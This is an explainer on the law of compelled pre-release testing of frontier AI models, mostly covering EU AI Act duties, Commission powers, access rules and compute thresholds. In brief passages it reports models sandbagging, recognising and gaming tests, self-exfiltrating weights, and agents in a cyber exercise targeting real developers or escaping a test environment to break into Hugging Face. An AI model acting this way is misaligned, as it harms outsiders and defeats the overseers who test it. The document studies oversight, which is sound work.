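# Legal authority to compel testing of AI models before release

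## What does it mean for a law to compel testing before release?

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or failed safeguards before people outside the developer can use it. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. Most of this testing happens because developers choose to do it or agree to let others do it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management in the field is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

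Those laws target frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. Researchers can use a definition that changes over time. *Data on AI Models*, from Epoch AI, for instance, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top 10 by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) on the day of its release, so the threshold rises as companies train larger models. But a company needs to know in advance whether a statute applies to it, so legislators usually set a fixed threshold for training compute, sometimes along with a revenue threshold.

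### What evaluators look for

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is one of the fuller accounts of what such testing involves. AISI is a government research body, not a regulator, and the report covers its work on more than 30 models. In cybersecurity, its staff check whether a model can find flaws in code or work its way through a simulated network. In chemistry and biology, they ask the model questions they have also asked people with PhDs, and they study how much it helps amateurs. Compared with a group that had only the internet, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus.

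Loss of control is harder to test directly, so AISI looks for abilities a model would need first, such as copying itself to other computers or deliberately underperforming in a test (sandbagging). It also tries to bypass the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, and it found a way past them in every system it tested. The scores in that report are a year old and today's models are well beyond them, but its list of concerns is still current.

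Results like these have changed releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in building biological weapons. Their review also warns that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

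### What evaluators need from the developer

An evaluator's access to a model limits what they can find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts through an interface and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers the whole model, including its internal signals and the ability to change its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

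Even black-box test results depend heavily on which version of the model the evaluator gets. A model that declines to help with a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or may have it and refuse to share it. If it is refusing, a user who gets around the refusal after release gets the knowledge. Developers therefore sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or switch off the filters around the model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI used a version of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 without safety filters in a cyber exercise in July 2026. Investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts by seven models, and Mythos 5 targeted real software developers outside the exercise.

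The case for also giving evaluators a model's weights is stronger when a regulator suspects the company of gaming a test. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that some risks can't be seen through an interface. It cites a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in which the nonprofit evaluator METR described its own set-up as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports an experiment that trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each could see. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditors measured unfair treatment of two groups, but deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Both tests used small classifiers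 built for the purpose, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to frontier models.

Time is the other constraint. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists tight query limits and mid-evaluation updates that invalidate earlier results as obstacles. A statute that grants a right to "test the model" without specifying the version, the depth and the number of days leaves most of this to the developer.

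### Five kinds of legal authority

"Mandatory testing" can refer to any of five legal arrangements. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with an invented example of each.

| Authority | What the law provides | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | The developer must run its own evaluations | A company must check whether its model helps amateurs make nerve gas, and may keep the answer to itself. |
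| Duty to report | The developer must give results or safety plans to a regulator or the public | A company must send its nerve gas results to a ministry two weeks before release. |
| Duty to be audited | The developer must let an independent body check its safety work | A company must let an outside laboratory repeat the nerve gas tests and inspect its records. |
| Power to test | A regulator can demand access to the model and evaluate it | The ministry orders the company to supply a helpful-only version, and government chemists question it for a month. |
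| Power to stop release | A regulator can delay, restrict or forbid release | The ministry forbids release until the model no longer gives working instructions. |

Legislators have to write each of these authorities separately, and they often write only some of them. A stronger authority does not automatically include the weaker ones.

California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier models, goes only partway toward compelled testing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it. Mission Local reported that the law does not require companies to hire outside auditors, although an earlier bill by the same state senator would have. The public can therefore read what a company reports about its safety work, but an independent body may not have checked it.

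An audit duty still does not let the state test the model itself. The auditor works for the developer or under contract to it, and a ministry that distrusts the findings cannot repeat the work unless another clause gives it access. If the regulator can use a power to test only once a model is on sale, the power may help with a recall, but the regulator cannot use it to compel testing before release.

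A law can also require testing but leave the decision to release with the company. In May 2026 the White House was considering a government review of new models that would not necessarily block any of them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That seems a little too strong, since officials who learn of a new hacking ability a month early can still warn the people who run hospitals and power grids.

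A government can stop a model under a law written for another purpose, without any right to examine the model first. On June 12, 2026, US export controls led to a halt in access to two Anthropic models, and access returned on July 1 after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The halt did not involve a testing statute.

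The EU's AI Act grants three escalating powers in three separate articles: to demand documents, to evaluate a model, and to require measures up to withdrawal from the market (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The powers to test a model and to stop its release can also belong to different bodies. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Washington, independent evaluators would examine models and the Commerce Department could act on their warnings, but only a federal judge could order a suspension.

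### Statute or voluntary agreement

Much of today's government testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. The Next Web pointed out that a company that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally release the model without submitting it for testing. Voluntary testing may be just as good as testing required by statute, but it gives the government no recourse if a developer refuses.

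A company whose consent is needed can also negotiate the terms of an investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An investigator with statutory powers would not have had to keep to the agreed questions.

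Some instruments fall between voluntary and mandatory. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but the duties it explains come from the AI Act and also bind companies that don't sign. So readers can tell little from the label "voluntary" until they know what happens to a company that ignores the document.

### Rules on models, rules on products

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the Act's rules on AI systems depend on the context of use, while its rules on general-purpose models apply to the model itself, regardless of how it is later used.

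A country can have strict approval rules for AI products but no authority over the release of a frontier model. Older approval regimes, such as those for drugs and cars, cover products, and the regulator asks whether a product is safe for a specific purpose. A health regulator may therefore hold back software that reads X-rays until the maker has shown that it works. The general model underlying that software may face no such check, even though it can also write code for an attacker. Because the model has no single purpose, a product regulator has no obvious starting point for assessing it.

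### Public release and internal deployment

Most of these laws first apply when a model is released or, in EU law's terms, "placed on the market", which means first supplied in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. Companies use their models well before that. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with helpful-only versions, and the model may have permissions no customer would get, such as writing to the company's code or launching new training runs.

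Tests before release guard mainly against what users might do with a model. They come too late if the model causes damage from inside the laboratory, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but KQED found that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In Europe, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were questioning that exemption after the summer's incidents. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats how far the Act covers internal deployment as an open question.

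### Why laws count training compute

A law that applies before release needs a trigger that someone can check before release. Training compute can be that trigger, but dangerousness can't, because that is what the tests are supposed to establish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders, including the firm that supplied the computing power, can potentially verify it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises roughly with capability, and it rises with cost, which keeps the burden on the richest companies.

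The study describes two ways of estimating the number of operations used to train a model. The first uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The second uses the size of the model and the amount of training text. For a standard language model, the usual rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13).

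Compute measures the effort spent on a model, which is becoming a less reliable guide to the model's danger, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, and developers now improve results considerably by letting a model work longer on each answer, which a count of training operations can miss. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, whereas Erben and colleagues would aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced.

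*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) sensibly recommends using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, but not to decide high-stakes questions directly. On that view, a company must test any model that crosses the compute threshold, but crossing it is little evidence of whether the model is safe to release.

### A worked case

Suppose a US company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of the number used to train Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. The company has tested the model itself and plans to release it worldwide in 30 days. Who can make the company test more, hand over the model, or delay the release?

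A worldwide release brings the company under the law of every country where it offers the model, regardless of the company's nationality. The testing it has already done may satisfy a duty to test, but does not meet a regulator's demand for access. Thirty days contain only 20 to 22 working days, so an outside evaluation of 20 working days would have to begin almost at once, leaving no time for a regulator to spend a week requesting documents first.

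## What must a developer do before releasing a model in the EU?

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two classes. Developers of ordinary ones mostly have to keep records and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but neither group needs permission to release a model.

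EU law calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that commissions a model and markets it under its own name. This section cites the articles as amended in July 2026.

### Which models the Act covers

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), depends on "significant generality", which a company can't easily measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says in its answers to companies' questions that 10^23 is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The rule has exceptions, since a model above the threshold may be too narrow to count and one below it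 may be general enough.

Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) counts as one model, including later versions with new names. So what newspapers call a new model may legally be an update to an old one. Outsiders often can't tell which it is, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

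Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original used, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

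### When a model has systemic risk

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to enter the stricter class. One is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a figure the Commission can change without a new Act. The other is designation, in which the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

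Developers may choose how to estimate their compute. They must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, such as text written by another model, unless that data is publicly accessible. They can leave out the compute used to train the model that generated the data. A small model trained on the output of a very large one can therefore stay below 10^25 floating-point operations while gaining some of the larger model's abilities.

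The Commission can designate a model for the stricter class using the criteria in Annex XIII. As enacted in 2024, and as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the criteria start with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu continues with benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of end-users. Market reach is another criterion, and the annex presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That presumption settles only one criterion, and the Commission must still decide whether the model belongs in the stricter class.

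On a strict reading of Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class even if its training used less than 10^25 operations. But the Commission has said it does not expect developers of models below that threshold to notify it or follow the safety duties unless it has designated their model. An unusually efficient model therefore stays outside the stricter rules until the Commission identifies and designates it.

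Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk. As of early December 2026, the Commission's pages on these articles, the code of practice and its enforcement powers show no such list and no designations. Writers on trade websites who call a well-known model "designated" are probably confusing designation with the presumption, which places a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in the class without a decision by anyone.

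### Notifying the Commission

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer's first filing is a notification to the Commission, due "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large pre-training run begins. For a frontier model, the notification is therefore normally due around the start of training, which may be months before release. It must show that the model meets the threshold but need not include test results, and there may be no finished model to test at that stage.

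A developer can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite its compute. It might show, for instance, that the model performs well below the most advanced ones. Pointing to safeguards generally won't work, because the Commission sees them as ways of managing a risk that the model still has. The safety duties continue to apply unless and until the Commission accepts the arguments.

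If a developer does not report a model and the Commission learns of it another way, the Commission can designate it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

### Keeping and publishing documents

Article 53 applies to both classes. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties:

- to keep technical documentation, covering how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation;
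- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The documentation requirement is the part of Article 53 that bears on testing. The developer must hand over the documentation only if the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asks for it. A company can therefore comply with Article 53 on release day without any official having seen its test results.

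A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from that duty and from the first two on the list if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Testing and reducing risk

Article 55 sets out the EU's duty to test, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the current text. Developers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware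 it runs on against attack.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the kinds of harm the Commission has named: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models escaping human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run for any of these, how long they should last, or what result would make a model unfit for release. It also does not mention outside evaluators, so the Act alone requires the developer to test but not to be audited.

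The article also sets no date for the evaluation. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to evaluation particularly before a model is first placed on the market, but a recital guides interpretation and does not create a duty by itself. The European Commission noted in 2025 that developers of models whose weights anyone can download may need to assess and mitigate risks before release, because the necessary measures may be harder to apply afterwards. A separate dispute, over how early in a model's life the duties begin, bears on the Commission's powers.

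Incident reporting can apply before release because it covers the developer's own security. The Commission treats serious breaches involving the model or its infrastructure as reportable. These include theft of the weights and "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short and gives developers little detail on how to comply. The EU addresses this with a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

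The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* first requires a safety and security framework, a standing document about how the company manages risk, which may cover several models. In it the company defines tiers of risk, explains which it considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It names who inside the company is responsible, and states whether anyone outside, such as a government, has a say in the decision to go ahead.

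The company must confirm the framework both within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

Testing under the Code continues throughout a model's life. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set themselves, for instance each time training compute reaches a certain level. Before release they must complete a full assessment, although they can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. They identify the risks, analyse each one, and decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process.

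The company makes that decision, using criteria that it wrote. This is the main weakness of the arrangement as a form of compelled testing, since two developers with the same test results could reach different conclusions and both follow their frameworks. However, a signatory has to justify its criteria to the AI Office in writing, so a developer that set an absurdly high tolerance for risk would be giving the regulator evidence of it. A signatory must also reassess its framework at least once a year after release, and it must usually match the state of the art in risk management.

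#### The model report

The second document is the model report, which describes a single model and sets out the developer's risk assessment and safeguards for it. Signatories must submit the report to the AI Office before placing the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and the law firm BCLP.

Under Measure 7.7 of the chapter, a developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report by the time of release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report explains why the company decided to proceed, but the detailed evidence can arrive after customers have started using the model.

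#### Outside evaluators

The Code goes further than Article 55 in calling for outside evaluation. Except in two cases, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves.

A developer can skip outside evaluation of a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one that has already been assessed. This spares companies from repeating work for a minor upgrade, though the developer initially makes the comparison itself. METR (2025) includes a heading for such models in a template that companies can use to write their frameworks.

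A developer can also go ahead if it looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons.

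The Code also gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. BCLP attributes these deadlines to the AI Act, but Article 55 of the Act requires reporting only "without undue delay".

Under the code's transparency chapter, signatories must finish their documentation before release and keep it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They normally have 14 days to supply it to companies that build on the model.

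### Who has signed, and what difference it makes

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

Meta is still bound by Articles 51 to 55 even though it declined to sign the Code. A signatory can show that it complies by adhering to the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as an adequate means of doing so. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

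Signing the Code does not give a developer a presumption of conformity, where the authorities start by assuming it complies. Article 55 gives that presumption to developers that follow a European harmonised standard. Under the Code's own text, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the AI Office may take adherence into account when it monitors a company, and may look favourably on a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

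The Code sets the four-week and two-week deadlines for the framework and requires developers to send a model report around release. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could propose a different schedule, and the Commission would have to judge whether it was adequate. A non-signatory might therefore release a model with no report on file, and any dispute over whether that was lawful would come after the release.

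### The timetable

| Date | What happens for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties start to apply to models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, developers had duties that the Commission couldn't enforce. It used the time for informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as still the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the summer's amendments, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI products, did not change these dates.

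The AI Office soon made formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August 2026 and reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and adds that the safety questions covered independent outside evaluation, which is the part of the Code with the widest exceptions.

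The 2027 deadline can also apply to new versions of older models, because everything built from one pre-training run counts as one model. Suppose a company first sold a model in June 2025 and releases a much improved version, built on the same run, in December 2026. The Commission accepts that the transition period can still cover such a release, so the developer may have until August 2027 to comply. In the meantime, the company could release a version with considerably stronger hacking abilities without the evaluation that Article 55 requires of newer models. This loophole closes when the transition period ends, but until then it favours companies that improve models from old runs over companies that start new ones.

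### The worked case in the EU

The US company in the example has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, 30 times the EU threshold, and plans to release it worldwide in 30 days. Assume that it started a new pre-training run in 2026 and has signed the whole Code. If today is day 0 and release is day 30, its obligations look like this:

| When | What the company must do | Who has this duty |
|---|---|---|
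| Within two weeks of learning that the run would pass 10^25 | Notify the Commission | Every developer above the threshold |
| Within four weeks of notification, and by day 16 | Confirm the safety framework, then give the AI Office a copy within five business days | Signatories |
| Before day 30 | Finish the full risk assessment, with outside evaluation unless an exception applies | Signatories; others must show that their own approach to Article 55 is adequate |
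| By day 30 | Appoint an EU representative, complete the documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary | Every developer from outside the EU with a model in this class |
| By day 30 | Send the model report, or an interim one with the full report up to 15 business days later | Signatories |
| After release | Report serious incidents | Every developer in this class, with fixed deadlines for signatories |

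The deadline for notifying the Commission passed long ago. At a steady pace, a 90-day training run of this size would cross 10^25 operations on its third day, and the company knew before the run began that it would. If the company never notified the Commission, it is already in breach and should do so now. The framework would be due four weeks from today, on day 28, but it must also be ready two weeks before release, so the deadline is day 16.

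Outside evaluation is the hardest item to fit in, because 20 business days of testing would fill most of the month. A company that first held a 20-day public call for evaluators would have almost no time left for testing. It could hardly rely on the exception for failed searches, which requires the company to have looked early. It would have to show that the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, postpone the release, or go ahead and explain its decision to the AI Office.

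None of these steps requires approval. Notification doesn't start a waiting period, and if the company's own assessment finds the risks acceptable, it can release the model on day 30 even if the Commission hasn't read the framework or commented on the model report. The Commission can also choose to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 to demand information, examine a model and restrict it. If the company submits an interim report on day 30, the AI Office might not receive the full risk assessment until three weeks after the model's release.

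## Can the European Commission test a model itself, or block it?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, test it, and order its developer to restrict it or take it off the EU market. National regulators can ask the Commission to use these powers but can't use them themselves. Lawyers disagree about whether the powers apply to a model that its developer hasn't yet released in the EU, because different parts of the AI Act support different answers.

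### What can prompt the Commission to act

The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, monitors developers on its own initiative. It can also act on requests and complaints, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A national market surveillance authority, which polices AI products in one member state, can ask it for help with an investigation, and a company that builds products on a model can complain to it about the model's developer.

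The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Act created, can issue a "qualified alert" about a risky model if a simple majority of its members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, so an alert could help when a release is close.

### Questions before tests

The Act lets the AI Office start with a formal conversation with the developer, called a structured dialogue. Before demanding access to a model, for instance, officials can ask about the developer's internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The dialogue is optional at every stage, so the AI Office can skip it if time is short.

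*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documentation that a developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The developer "shall supply" what the Commission requests. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

Developers of general-purpose models have to answer the Commission's requests for information, because it can fine them if they don't. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. That title could mislead a company that knows the Act's rules on AI products, under which, as Mondaq explains, nobody has to answer a simple request.

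The Commission can use an information request to get the results of tests the developer has already run, but it needs a separate power to run new tests.

### The power to test

The Commission's power to evaluate a model is in Article 92, which its *Article 92* page reproduces. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, but the article doesn't require the Board to agree.

The AI Office also needs one of two grounds. It can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if its information requests have not produced enough to tell. It can also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risks at EU level. Article 92 mentions an alert from the scientific panel as a typical reason for such an investigation, but it requires neither an alert nor an earlier information request, so the AI Office could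 go straight to testing a frontier model.

The Commission can test a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons and a deadline with each demand.

### Orders and fines

If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer to take measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

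- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54, which covers the EU representative. It doesn't list Article 55, which contains the duty to test, so it doesn't expressly let the Commission order a developer to run safety tests that it has skipped.

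The Commission has ways around this gap. It could test the model itself and then order safeguards, or fine the developer for infringing Article 55. It could also restrict the model, since the clause on restriction and withdrawal is subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could take an untested model off the market more easily than it could order the missing tests, though a court would probably expect it to try a milder measure first.

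During a structured dialogue, a developer can also offer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

Articles 91 and 93 both use the word "request", but only Article 91 adds that the developer must do as the Commission asks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the obligation to comply with Article 93 requests comes from the developer's general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3). The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a measure, which has the same effect. But it can't turn off a model itself and depends on the company to comply.

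The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets one ceiling for all fines on developers of general-purpose models: 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if a developer, intentionally or through negligence, does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignores an information request or answers it misleadingly;
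- ignores a measure;
- refuses access for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or refusing access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. A lower maximum would give companies a reason to refuse. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of at most €200 million for keeping evaluators out, when the tests might expose it to a fine of €600 million. Under Article 101, it risks €600 million whether it refuses the tests or the tests reveal a violation.

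The article is less clear about whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, if a company keeps refusing. It mentions these payments in its rules for setting the amount, but the opening sentence, which gives the Commission its power, mentions only fines. Before fining anyone, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

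### What access to a model includes

The Act leaves the details of access to an implementing regulation, in which the Commission sets binding rules for how it will apply a law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission can demand whatever access suits the purpose of the evaluation. This may include the model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may also include every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, so the Commission could ask for a helpful-only version if staff can use one.

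Developers must also ensure that technical constraints don't materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and query volume, so a developer can't meet the demand with an interface too slow to be useful. The regulation doesn't fix how long an evaluation lasts. Each decision sets a time limit for providing access, and the developer can ask for an extension if it gives reasons.

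The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train the model to pass them. Some questions may also be dangerous in themselves, for instance if they draw on classified knowledge about weapons.

When the Commission chooses outside experts, Articles 3 and 4 require it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude experts with these links. A strict exclusion would be hard to apply, because some of the most qualified organisations gained their experience by working with developers.

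The Commission normally finds experts through an open call, and it can keep a standing list so that it doesn't need a new call each time. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The developer can object to an expert's independence but cannot veto the appointment.

### An emergency ban

Article 5(3) of the regulation comes closest in EU law to a power to stop the release of a general-purpose model. It lets the Commission order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

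The article doesn't set a maximum duration for such a ban or require a hearing beforehand. Oddly, it provides for interim measures only before the Commission opens formal proceedings. The Commission's March draft already included the power, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final text raised the minimum time developers have to answer preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

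It is doubtful whether the Commission could give itself this power. An implementing act can set out how to carry out a law but can't add to its substance. The regulation specifically cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act as its basis. The first covers the arrangements for evaluations, and the second covers the arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim measures or bans. When legislators wanted the Commission to have such a power over online platforms, they wrote it into the Digital Services Act itself.

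The Commission could argue that it has the power to ban a model temporarily. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, even though the regulation then in force didn't mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late. The AI Act also already lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model, so it could describe an interim ban as a faster use of a power it has. The argument is reasonably strong for a model already on sale but weaker for an unreleased one, because the Commission would first have to show that the Act applies to the model. The Court hasn't ruled on the point.

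### Models that are not yet on the market

The argument that the Commission can't test a model before release starts with the scope of the Act, which applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The definition of these models in Article 3(63), which the Commission quotes in its guidelines, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 in the preamble adds that developers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market. If an unreleased model isn't legally a general-purpose AI model, the Commission can't evaluate it under Article 92.

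The argument that the Commission can act before a model's release starts with the duty to notify, which usually applies before training is complete. That duty would be pointless if the Act did not cover any model until its release. But the duty can also support the opposite conclusion, because legislators knew how to impose a duty before release and did so expressly here.

The European Commission also relies on a model's life cycle. Under its guidelines, this begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and developers must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from then on. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu takes this to mean that the duties apply from the start of pre-training, once a model qualifies. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they bind nobody else, and only the Court of Justice can interpret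 the Act authoritatively.

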